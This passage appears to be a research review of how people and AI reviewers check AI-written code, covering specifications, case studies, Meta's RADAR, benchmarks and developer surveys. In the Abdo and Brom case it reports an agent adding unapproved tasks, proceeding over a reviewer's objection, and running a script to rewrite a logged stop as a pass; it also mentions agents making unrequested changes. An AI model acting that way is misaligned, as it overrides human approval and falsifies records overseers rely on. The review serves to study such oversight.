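Lahiri proposes measuring two properties of a specification. A sound specification accepts correct behaviour, and a complete one rejects incorrect behaviour. "No refund may exceed the price" is sound but incomplete, because a program that never pays a refund would satisfy it. A tool can estimate both properties before any code exists, from examples with known answers. It checks that the specification accepts the right answers, then changes them and counts how many wrong ones the specification rejects. Someone must still supply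 the examples, and if none includes a partial refund, the tool will not reveal that the specification lacks a rule for partial refunds.

Experts also overlook missing conditions in specifications, even when formal notation has removed the ambiguity. In one case, expert reviewers had labelled an AI-written formal specification for finding the common elements of two lists as "strong", even though a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Across the evaluation, the automatic method found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that people had missed.

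People seem to do much better when they judge examples. The tool TiCoder generates several candidate programs from one request, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 40% of AI-written programs without the tool and 84% with it. The programs were small benchmark problems, and Lahiri notes that generating many candidates becomes expensive for larger ones.

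The shop's support staff could answer a question about a partial refund in seconds, without reading a specification. But TiCoder would generate such a question only if its candidate programs handled partial refunds differently. If they all supported only full refunds, someone who knows the customers would have to think of the example.

### A specification detailed enough to rebuild the code

One objection to Jain's proposal was that a specification complete enough to replace the code would be about as long as the code. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) provides evidence against this from 72 coding sessions at Meta. A language model wrote a specification from each finished change and the conversation that produced it. A second agent, which had not seen the original code, then rebuilt the change from the specification alone.

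The rebuilt versions scored an average of 5.06 out of 6 for similarity to the original behaviour. Tests were worth half of the points, checks of individual behaviours a third, and an AI's overall judgement the rest. The average rose to 5.74 after Paltenghi and Chandra had the specifications revised. On average, the specifications were 5.6 times shorter than the diffs.

That is still much longer than a page of rules. At the same ratio, a specification for the shop's 5,000-line change would be about as long as 900 lines of code. If it took as long to read as that much code, the review would take a little over two hours instead of one and prevent about 2.4 units of harm per hour instead of 5.4, which is still well above the 0.16 from reading lines with only ordinary errors.

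Some of the extra length comes from decisions that look like line-level details. One change rewrote a tool that deletes a customer's leftover records. The detailed specification said to skip a customer only if two lists were both empty. The developer's summary omitted this rule, and the program rebuilt from it stopped when either list was empty. An error in such a rule could be as serious as the shop's reversed comparison, and a reviewer would have to find it among 34 requirements.

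A high score shows that the specification matches the code, including any mistakes in the code. For the refund feature, an accurate specification would include a rule to refuse any refund smaller than the price. The method is worth trying because that mistake might be much easier to notice in plain English than as a reversed symbol in the code. Paltenghi and Chandra leave it to future work to test whether people can review changes effectively this way.

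### Three cases that relied on other checks

A single case can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is. Without a comparison project in which people read the code, the case also cannot show whether reading it would have prevented more harm.

#### The banking simulation

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) describes using ChatGPT to write a simulation of transfers between six bank accounts. The program had 106 lines at first and 265 with scheduled transfers included. Farchi, who works at IBM Research, wrote the specification in plain language with some mathematics and resolved ambiguities that ChatGPT pointed out. He relied on a proof that a transfer never changes the total amount of money, rather than reading the code line by line. He also had the program check the total before and after each transfer, and the check never failed.

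When ChatGPT translated the specification into a formal notation, it omitted the rule that the source account must belong to the user making the transfer. This would have let a user take money from someone else's account, the same kind of flaw as the refund page that shows customers other people's refunds. The proof did not expose the omission, because the total stays the same whoever owns the money. Farchi found it by reading the translation.

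The proof also depends on an unstated assumption that the two accounts are different. The specification doesn't forbid a transfer from an account to itself, and in that case the proof's formula gives the account two conflicting new balances, neither of which preserves the total. Farchi reviewed the specification and the proof closely, but the problem remained. The check in the running program could catch a coding mistake of this kind only if a run included such a transfer.

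As the specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped tasks or sections without saying so. A team that reviews only specifications would find this especially hard to notice, because the specification they approved still contains the missing rule. The study includes no proof that the code meets the specification, and Farchi judged the code by inspecting the simulation's output himself. He also cautions that conservation of money is an unusually convenient property to prove.

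#### The healthcare platform

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and other work. The operator, who had no formal software training, built it with coding agents and could not realistically review the code. She approved the approach to each feature before the agent started, tried the result in a private test version and decided when to release it. Another agent reviewed each change without seeing the conversation that produced it.

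This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly, but less well for hidden functions such as backups. Several monitors confirmed that intermediate steps of a backup had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned results, so if 20 of 100 checks failed to run and 76 of the other 80 passed, the operator would see a pass rate of 95%.

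In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and disrupted operations by repeatedly trying to repair it. A better specification would not necessarily have prevented any of these problems, because the operator knew what she wanted but the checks measured something else. She would learn more from restoring a backup once than from reading another page of requirements about backups.

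The operator came to distrust tests that merely passed, so she recreated past failures to see whether the tests would catch them. The shop could do the same by putting the reversed comparison back into the code. Her checks addressed 69 of 84 items from four outside security references, but Ferris and Bonilla caution that this does not show that the platform was secure. Their study draws on two interviews with her and six months of project records, and they do not claim that the workflow reduced defects.

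#### The workflow with an approval at every stage

Abdo and Brom analysed nine features from their own projects, but only four were software. The rest were books or research documents. A person had to approve a written decision, a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before an agent began any of the tasks, but Abdo and Brom do not say that the code went unread. After each group of tasks, the main agent compared the changed files with those the tasks were allowed to change.

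An AI reviewer also read each document. In the four projects with surviving reports, its first review flagged a problem serious enough to block the work in 15 of 20 documents, including all four specifications. The most common problems were unsupported technical claims and subjective acceptance criteria. Nobody checked how many of these findings were real defects. The reviewer raised at least one problem in 106 of 111 reports, so it may have been too quick to object.

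Approval failed in one project because the main agent misread a vague reply from the authors. It had asked whether to keep or replace the figures in a chapter, took the reply as consent to replace them, and added four tasks to the approved list. The AI reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The main agent edited them and started the work within two minutes without asking the authors, who later had the work reversed.

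The main agent also decided what to do about the results of its own checks. It recorded unauthorised file changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped for only four of those 11. After logging one stop, it ran a script to change the record to a pass, but the script altered the wrong row. Most of the unauthorised changes came from the authors' requests or from file-synchronisation software, so the checks do not reveal a dangerous agent, but they show why an agent should not be able to overrule a limit meant to constrain it. Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the checks and enforce the stops, but have not tested this.

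Reading the finished work was still useful. In four tasks, an agent noted that the text of a chapter did not refer to two of its figures. Nobody acted on the notes until the authors read the chapter.

Abdo and Brom also summarise a case by Abenhaim in which no person reviewed the code. After 14 rounds of refining the specification against the existing code, an agent reworked part of a 717,725-line program. Another 17 rounds then compared the new code with the specification. The process fixed 201 defects before anyone ran the program. That is good evidence that repeated comparison finds mistakes, but the count doesn't show how many remained, and the project had no independent test that could measure this.

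### Errors that remain after a proof

A computer-checked proof can guarantee that code meets its specification, a guarantee that Farchi's study lacked. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems with such proofs. Each system keeps copies of data consistent across several machines, using a protocol that is notoriously hard to implement correctly.

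Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching and found no bugs in the proved protocols. Mature systems without proofs have many bugs of this kind, so the proofs appear to have worked. The 16 bugs they did find were elsewhere:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk or clients | 11 | A server expected to receive a whole request at once and crashed when it received only part of one |
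| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not guarantee that a repeated request would take effect only once |

Reviewing the specification alone would have addressed only two of the 16 bugs. Most of the others came from false assumptions about the proved code's surroundings, so they most resemble interface errors. The systems had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines each, but the components where the bugs occurred typically had only a few hundred. A person could read that much in about an hour at the pace in the refund example. Testing may work better than reading, however, since a tool that Fonseca and colleagues built to test these components could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

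All three systems were human-written prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to estimate precise shares. The testing company Antithesis describes a similar problem in production software in *finding bugs in raft implementations*. Raft, the protocol behind one of the three systems, has a formal specification of its core, but programmers still introduce bugs through mistaken assumptions when they implement it.

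The same could happen in the shop. A proof that the order service calculates every refund correctly would not prevent the confusion of cents and euros, because the proof would not cover the payment service.

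## Automatic checks, AI reviewers and sorting changes by risk

The refund example puts the specification first largely because it assumes automatic checks catch 80% of line errors but only 10% of specification errors. Those percentages are invented, so the actual catch rates at each level matter. The calculation should also include AI reviewers, because they find some errors that tests miss.

### What a program can check at each level

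A program can check code only against a rule, either a general one that applies to all software or one that someone wrote for the project. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, classifies defects by whether anyone could write such a rule. For the shop, that gives roughly the following:

| Level | What a program can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whether the code passes a test for each written rule | Partial refunds, which no rule mentions |
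| Architecture | Whether the parts depend on each other only in permitted ways | The second refund record, if nobody wrote that only one service may keep one |
| Interface | Whether both services accept the agreed message | Cents read as euros, if the agreement says only "whole number" |
| Implementation | Types, suspicious patterns and test results | The reversed comparison, if every test refunds the full price |

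A person can close most of these gaps by writing the missing rule. Once the shop's developers state that only the payment service may store refunds, a program can enforce this on every later change, so the hour they spent on the architecture keeps preventing harm. Zietsman expects some design problems to remain because they depend on intent that nobody recorded, such as a half-finished move to a new structure. A program also can't detect that a written rule is wrong.

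Tests can also be wrong. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines session transcripts from a codebase that Claude wrote entirely. In about 105 rounds of code generation, a check failed eight times because the new test was wrong and four times because the code was wrong. It failed three more times because the agent had changed the code correctly but left an outdated test in place. An agent that trusts a wrong test may break correct code to make the test pass. These counts include only mistakes that a check exposed, and checks that never run can't expose any, as the failed monitors in the healthcare case showed.

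### How many known defects AI reviewers find

In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs that developers had introduced. They started from the bugs in SWE-bench and traced the lines that each fix changed back to the pull request that had added them. The AI reviewer read that pull request and had to find the bug without being told there was one. Of the 584 cases, 174 came from the part of SWE-bench that people had checked.

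In March 2026, GPT-5.2 found 27% of the 174 known bugs in one pass, and 33% when it had to reread the change for what it had missed. Only about one in twenty comments from the second method identified the known bug. Many of the others were valid points about something else, but a person would still have to read them.

The benchmark labels each bug with a category from a 1984 book on testing. "Structural" sounds like architecture but means wrong logic, control flow or arithmetic, so it belongs to the implementation. "Coding" is narrower, covering syntax errors and misleading comments. The March paper plots the reviewers' results by category and calls them effective on structural and interface bugs. The November update, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), lists the percentages. These are for reviewers that reread their work, averaged over three AI judges:

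| Category | Known bugs | GPT-5.2 found | GPT-5-mini found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 144 | 36% | 34% |
| Interface, integration and system (includes architecture) | 19 | 30% | 37% |
| Requirements, features and functionality | 7 | 0% | 14% |
| Data | 3 | 0% | 33% |
| Memory | 1 | 0% | 33% |

The checked set has no bugs labelled as coding, security or concurrency. It has only seven requirements bugs, too few to support the idea that people should concentrate on requirements, although the reviewers' low detection rates there are consistent with it. Pereira and colleagues draw no conclusion from any group smaller than ten. The reviewers did about as well on interface bugs as on logic bugs. Both GPT models found nearly half of the high-severity bugs and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

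Pereira and colleagues selected bugs in a way that excluded many upper-level mistakes. A language model discarded any case it classified as one that careful review could not have prevented, and its instructions put every new feature in that category. The shop's missing partial refunds would probably have been discarded, since a developer would add them later as a feature. The benchmark also omits bugs whose faulty lines came from more than one pull request, which excludes mismatches between two services that developers changed separately.

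Usefulness is even harder to measure than detection. One AI judge rated 96% of GPT-5-mini's single-pass comments as useful, while another rated 37% of them as useful. On average, the judges rated 78% of comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but the tool found only 8% of the known bugs. A team that buys an AI reviewer because developers like its comments could get very little protection against bugs.

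These reviewers saw only the change and its description, and could not run anything. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) let three newer models, all Claude 5.5, read the whole project and run their own tests on 90 agent-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

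At high effort, the strongest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones, at about 12 cents per review. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest, accepted 28 of the wrong patches, at less than a cent per review. About one in six of the Django patches that pass the benchmark is wrong. If incoming patches were wrong at that rate, 83% would be correct before review, and 91% of those Opus accepted would be correct.

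In the refund calculation, if an AI reviewer caught 55% of the line errors that tests miss, reading all 5,000 lines by hand would prevent about 0.07 units of harm per hour instead of 0.16. Reading the riskiest 500 lines of a change with one severe error would prevent about 22 instead of 48, which is still more than the 5.4 from reviewing the specification. This assumes that a person finds the errors the AI reviewer misses as easily as other errors, but they may well be harder to find.

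The detection rate depends on what the specification requires. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the description of the problem may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so some of the apparent misses may have been correct decisions. Shen and colleagues found that every model did best when the description clearly required the behaviour, but it did so for only six patches. A clearer specification may therefore help a machine find errors in the code, even if nobody reads it.

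### Bugs that depend on outside knowledge

In March 2026, Zietsman tested what happens when the code does not contain the rule a reviewer needs. Each of three experiments used five short Python functions, each with one planted bug. An AI reviewer examined every function five times without a specification.

The first set contained five textbook mistakes, such as a search loop that stops at the wrong point, and Claude found all of them every time. The second set broke conventions of particular trades. Claude always flagged a function that charged one flat tax rate instead of a rate for each bracket, and in four runs out of five it flagged another that calculated investors' shares from the wrong company valuation. In all five runs, it missed that a function estimated interest rates linearly where bond traders use a logarithmic method, and instead criticized how the data was sorted.

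The third set went to four reviewers:

| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Medical code accepted as a main diagnosis, against the coding guidelines | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
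| Wrong calculation of the check digit in a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong calculation of an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In every run, Claude stated the swapped fuel reserve values as the official rule and declared the code correct. A person who read only its verdict would have become more confident in code that contained a dangerous mistake.

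The experiments cover only fifteen functions. Five runs of one model on the same function are closer to one observation than to five. The percentages therefore show that detection can range from 0% to 100%, but not how often a team should expect either result. Zietsman chose the bugs to test a hypothesis rather than sampling them from real projects. Tests written from specifications caught every bug, but the person who wrote them already knew where the bugs were. Small hints also affected detection, as when Zietsman removed an unused import from the gas function and Amazon Q's score fell from five out of five to two.

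An accident in the second experiment may be more informative than the scores. In the first run, the comments at the top of the functions still stated the correct conventions, so the reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove them and start again to test review without a specification. For the shop, this suggests writing down rules that exist only in its own policies, such as who approves a refund after 90 days. No model could have learned such a rule in training, but stating it in one sentence might be enough for a machine to check the code against it.

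### Human and AI reviews of instruction files

Many projects contain instruction files for coding agents, which list the commands to run, the conventions to follow and what to leave alone. These files are closer to specifications than to code, and a compiler can't check whether an instruction is sensible. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in 2,246 popular projects. In 72% of these pull requests, nobody made a substantive comment on the instructions. Most of the 2,870 also changed other files, which may have distracted reviewers.

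People and AI reviewers raised different concerns when they commented. Missing information accounted for 24.6% of people's concerns and 5.4% of AI reviewers', while formatting and spelling accounted for 2.8% and 19.0%. People also asked whether a rule should exist at all, which AI reviewers hardly ever did. One person objected to letting an agent display any file, because the agent might read the project's passwords and send them to the model's provider. Reviewing ordinary diffs could not prevent this, because the agent could do it without changing any code.

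Yang and colleagues then gave three AI reviewers 446 of these pull requests, with access to the whole project, and counted how many of 1,912 validated concerns from human reviewers the AI reviewers also raised. OpenCode raised 3.9%, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%. Of the missed concerns with a known outcome, 71% had led the pull request's author to change something.

These low figures may understate the value of the AI reviews, which received no credit for valid problems that the human reviewers had missed. Human reviewers also differ a great deal, and the study does not report how many of the concerns a second person would have repeated. Codex scored low partly because about a third of its reviews were very short dismissals. Still, Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark of ordinary code review in which individual tools recovered 20% to 32%. The contrast is some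 of the best evidence that AI reviewers do worse on intent than on code, although the two benchmarks may differ in other ways.

### When one model writes the code, the tests and the review

Suppose the shop's agent writes an order service that sends amounts in cents, wrongly assuming that the payment service takes cents. It tests the order service with a stand-in for the payment service that also takes cents, so the tests pass. An AI reviewer built on the same model makes the same assumption and approves the change. The customer then receives €9,000 instead of €90.

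This is a correlated blind spot, in which checks that look separate fail together. If two reviewers each miss half of the errors, a quarter of the errors get past both when their misses are unrelated, but half do when they miss the same ones. In that second case, the second review catches nothing new and only makes people more confident. Jain assumes something close to this case in warning that a second agent would share the first one's blind spots.

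Some research suggests that an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. Zietsman cites work by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen in which several models voting on a solution tended to converge on the same plausible but wrong answer. Another cited study found that models wrote tests aimed at the kinds of mistakes models make, while human programmers' mistakes were more varied. But Zietsman acknowledges that none of the cited studies directly measured how often an agent and a reviewer miss the same errors when they have no specification.

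The experiments suggest that different models miss some, but not all, of the same problems. Gemini always found the swapped fuel reserves that Claude and Codex never found, so a reviewer from another company can help. Even related models differ: Amazon Q runs on an older Claude model, yet it missed the ship-number bug that Claude always found. In the instruction-file study, the best reviewer found 75 of the concerns humans had raised, and the three reviewers together found 132, only three of which were found by all of them. Adding reviewers doesn't help when every model lacks the same fact, as with the medical code.

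Shared training data can also mislead a reviewer. Opus 5.5 had apparently memorised many of Django's official fixes. In reviews where its memory of the fix seemed to decide the verdict, it accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches, compared with 54 of 117 in the other reviews. Shen and colleagues caution that those 48 patches may have been harder to judge.

Giving an AI reviewer more structured instructions may not solve the problem. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, compared a structured review procedure with an unstructured prompt of similar length on five files that control what AI agents may do. The structured procedure seemed better at first, although in one document a human quality engineer found three problems that both versions of the AI review had missed. The procedure's advantage disappeared when Kwon repeated the test in separate sessions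 with blind scoring. In a later test with 184 runs, the choice of model mattered more, and the procedure did no better than a one-sentence prompt. The sample is tiny, but the result resembles the experiments in which checklists failed to help human reviewers.

The shop would probably gain more from a check whose answer comes from outside the model, because such a check doesn't require the model to notice its own mistake. A support worker can say what a customer who returned one shirt should receive, and a test against the real payment service can show what the customer actually receives.

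### How Meta decides which changes can skip human review

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) combines rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer. Adams and colleagues describe it as a series of filters, and a diff that fails any filter goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR first classifies each diff by its source, because different sources need different safeguards. A codemod is a program that applies one kind of edit across many files, and a runbook is a prepared prompt that steers RACER, Meta's maintenance agent.

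| Source | What must be approved in advance | Limit on the risk score | AI review of each diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | The edit itself | None | No |
| Codemod that uses a language model | The codemod's configuration | Set by the organisation | Yes |
| RACER runbook | The runbook, based on its record | Safest 50% for trusted runbooks, 20% for others | Yes |
| Person | The author's role and experience | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

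RADAR then applies its eligibility rules. A runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and people must rarely have reverted or rejected its changes. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which can reach 2,000 diffs for a trusted one. RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by a US law on financial reporting, and code that requires additional reviews. It also excludes runbooks with "test" in their names, so that agents can't alter tests without human oversight. This is a sensible precaution against correlated mistakes, since later changes depend on those tests.

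The third filter is the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Each part of Meta can set its own limit on the score. One part has in effect switched this filter off for automated diffs and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

The AI reviewer then reads the diff and looks for signs of safety, such as the removal of unused code, and signs of risk, such as a logic error or a large structural change. It can approve the diff only if every part looks safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the diff to a person.

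Tests and other deterministic checks must also pass. An approved automated diff then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it, before it is merged into Meta's code. If a person wrote the diff, RADAR may let the author merge it before a colleague reviews it or, under stricter conditions, waive the review.

### What the incident rates can and cannot show

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them. The diffs it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other diffs.

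RADAR chooses safe changes on purpose, and that selection could account for the whole difference, so these ratios do not show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example target for the risk score of flagging 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. A score that good would leave 40% of the incidents among the other 90% of diffs, so the unflagged diffs would cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones, even if people reviewed every diff the same way. Restricting RADAR to routine work such as deleting unused code would widen the gap further.

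The ratios may also make RADAR look safer than it is, because they cover all the diffs it reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. Any of those that developers abandoned could not have caused an incident. Counting only the diffs that RADAR merged could raise its rates by up to 61%, which would change a ratio of one-fiftieth to about one thirty-first.

Meta could measure what human review would have added by sending a random sample of eligible diffs to people and comparing their incidents with those from the rest. The published study did not do this. The closest substitute is a footnote, in which experts apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of the incidents that occurred. This is the right comparison, but the paper does not report how many incidents there were or how the experts decided.

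The evidence on looser thresholds is weaker still. Meta raised a limit on the risk score so that the safest 50% of diffs could qualify instead of the safest 25%, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues write that safety did not suffer, but they give only one incident ratio for the whole rollout, so readers outside Meta can't tell whether the newly admitted diffs were more dangerous. If those diffs made up a tenth of the total and were five times as likely as the rest to cause an incident, the overall rate would have risen by 40%. They also acknowledge that changes in the sources RADAR accepted, its models or its validation rules may have coincided with the looser limit.

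Median time in review was 35% lower for diffs that RADAR handled, but Adams and colleagues do not report whether people then examined risky diffs more closely or found more defects in them. They also point out that review spreads knowledge of the code, and that this benefit may shrink if RADAR takes over more of the reviewing.

### Sorting by risk and choosing a level

Meta's figure of 60% of incidents in 10% of diffs is an example target for the score, not a measured result. If a score met that target, a flagged diff would be six times as likely as the average diff to cause an incident. The refund example assumed the same proportions for the riskiest 500 lines within one change, but Meta's score ranks whole diffs, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

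Scores for parts of a change would be more useful to a reviewer who has already opened it. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes tools that show risk and confidence for each segment, so that reviewers can spend more effort on the riskier ones. A language model presents its guesses as confidently as its routine work, and a reviewer can't ask it for its reasons as they could a colleague. The proposal is based on a design study with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 professionals, which show what developers want but not whether such signals would be accurate.

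Sorting by risk can compete with choosing a level of review when a team relies on the score alone. If the score is computed from diffs, the team has in effect chosen to review finished code. Such a score arrives too late to direct anyone to a bad specification when it would be easiest to fix, and it doesn't cover a command that an agent runs on a live database, because the command produces no diff. A model trained to predict production incidents will also favour the kinds of mistakes that companies record as incidents. The missing partial refunds would mostly bring complaints, so the model might rank them as safe.

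RADAR combines the two approaches. For a codemod with fixed rules, people review the specification by checking the edit once, then leave thousands of diffs unread. For a runbook, they rely mostly on its record and on automatic review of each diff. A person reviews changes to business logic that need human judgement. Each kind of change gets human attention at the level where a mistake would otherwise spread or get past automatic review.

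A risk score alone would not make it practical to read every flagged change in full. If one diff in 1,000 causes an incident, a team using a score that met Meta's target would still have to review about 167 flagged diffs for each one that would cause an incident. If each diff were as large as the shop's refund feature, one person would need about a year of working time to read them all and would have only an even chance of noticing the error.

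## Surveys and experiments on what developers check and understand

The formula for harm prevented per hour counts only the errors a reviewer finds in the change under review. Reading code also teaches the reviewer how the program works, which may help them find errors faster in later changes. The main objection to leaving code unread is that people who stop reading it will lose the ability to judge its architecture. If that is right, a team that reads only specifications and plans will slowly get worse at reviewing them. Surveys record what developers say they read, and a few small experiments measure what they understand.

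### What developers say they check

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. To review agents' code, 63% compare the output with the requirements, 56% inspect diffs and 53% try to understand the approach behind a change. Fewer rely on automatic tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). Respondents could pick several answers, and at least 19% both compare the output with the requirements and inspect diffs. But 69% agree that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents.

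Developers most often said they interrupted a running agent because it had misread the task or was going the wrong way (65%), because its approach was mistaken or needlessly complicated (54%), or because it was making changes nobody had asked for (51%). A risky or destructive command was a reason for 34%. As in the session logs, mistakes about intent and design may top the list because they are easy to notice rather than because they do the most harm.

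Developers who carefully review agent-written code are not much more careful about agents' actions. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands, reading secrets and changing production settings. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all agent-written code, 61% often approve at least one of these types without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Only 20% of all respondents log or audit agents' actions.

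For four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, developers who inspect diffs gave approval without close review less often. But 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Limits on what an agent can delete may help more than warnings about deleted databases.

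These are all self-reports from volunteers, most of whom were paid. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions and discarded 251 because people had finished implausibly fast, so the percentages are rough.

### Reading code without fully understanding it

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a media and events company. Of the respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, but only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In response to another question, 58% said they understand a change's intent but not every detail, while 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on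 the architecture.

The 18% weakens the objection somewhat, because most of these respondents work in places where people do read the code. Reading diffs does not seem to give reviewers a good view of the architecture, at least the way busy teams do it. However, CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI reviewer and benefits if human reviewers look overwhelmed. The 26% also leaves out anyone who was only fairly confident. The problem is not new either. Wu and colleagues cite a 2013 Microsoft study by Bacchelli and Bird, which found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the change.

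Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at one large software company. They found that AI makes it possible and necessary for reviewers to concentrate on design and intent, but also makes doing so harder. Developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. The strategies they found most useful were better support and resources for review, moving some of the burden to earlier stages, and directing reviewers' attention to what matters most.

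*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) describes how five practitioners have reorganized their work into layered supervision. Specifications and instruction files guide the agent before it writes anything, automatic checks enforce the rules a program can test, and people concentrate on architecture and long-term maintenance. One interviewee estimated that two-thirds of the time now goes into refining specifications. He also said that manually reviewing a change takes three to four times as long as generating it.

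Another interviewee said that when review fell behind, his team's project accumulated AI-written changes for several months, until its architectural problems became visible and the team had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature. He also said he could no longer change some parts of a system because he couldn't trace why they had been put there. The objection predicts this kind of loss, but this is one person's account, and the team might have kept its understanding by reviewing plans more carefully instead of reading more code.

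### How weaker understanding could make reviews worse

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how this decline might happen. The Carnegie Mellon University team collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and drew a sample of 3,100 about code review. Language models labelled the claims in the sample and attached a quotation to each label. The researchers then worked out by hand how the claims fit together and identified 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

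One of these factors is lost intent. A reviewer who finds two refund tables in a colleague's code can ask whether the second one is deliberate. If an agent wrote the code and nobody decided whether to have a second table, the reviewer has to reconstruct a reason that may never have existed. According to the theory, this makes review slower and less accurate even when reviewers try hard, and it makes them less willing to review well. A reviewer with time to read a record of the agent's session could recover some of the reasoning.

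The theory also includes a feedback loop. Reviewers with a heavy load skim, so they learn less about the code, a shortfall that Agarwal and colleagues call comprehension debt. They then review the next change less well and learn even less from it. They also get less practice writing code, which many of the quoted practitioners consider the basis of reviewing skill.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among teams that knowingly put off understanding code because it worked. One developer said that when you later want to refactor such code, "you have no way to begin." Some of these teams have agents diagnose bugs and rely on tests to validate the repairs.

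One proposition in the theory directly challenges Jain's plan to review specifications instead of diffs. According to this proposition, concentrating on intent and architecture increases comprehension debt even when people review thoroughly, because they never learn how the lines of code produce the behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a claim for others to test. Their sources overrepresent vocal early adopters and vendors, and a worry repeated by thousands of people may still be wrong. Under the theory, decline isn't inevitable, because AI can also improve reviewers' skills, and the outcome depends on how a team organises review.

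### Why the trend on GitHub is hard to interpret

Agarwal and colleagues turned to theory because they could not explain their own data. In their sample of public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for people's pull requests. The drop looks encouraging, as if projects had at first merged agents' work unchecked and later begun to treat it like anyone else's.

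But for 40.1% of agents' requests, the only person who looked at the result was the one who had told the agent what to do. The comparable figure for people's requests was 21.5%. Agents' requests receive more independent review than people's if the person who instructed the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that person counts as the author. Either choice is defensible, so Agarwal and colleagues do not think the data can settle whether oversight is getting stronger or weaker.

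They also cite a study by Yu, Liu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' changes over time and commented less. Developers may now review more changes, but less thoroughly. GitHub records that someone approved a change, but not whether they understood it.

### Experiments on comprehension

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested understanding directly. They had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files, and the other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Afterwards, the students answered twelve unannounced questions about their own code, mostly without seeing it.

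| Question | Correct with the agent | Correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent's users had finished the game faster and more accurately, but they did little better than guessing on the first question. Forgetting which of two equivalent versions you submitted is a minor handicap compared with not knowing what the code is for. The groups did equally well on the last question, which comes closest to what a reviewer has to judge. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that the agent's users understood how the site behaved without understanding its code.

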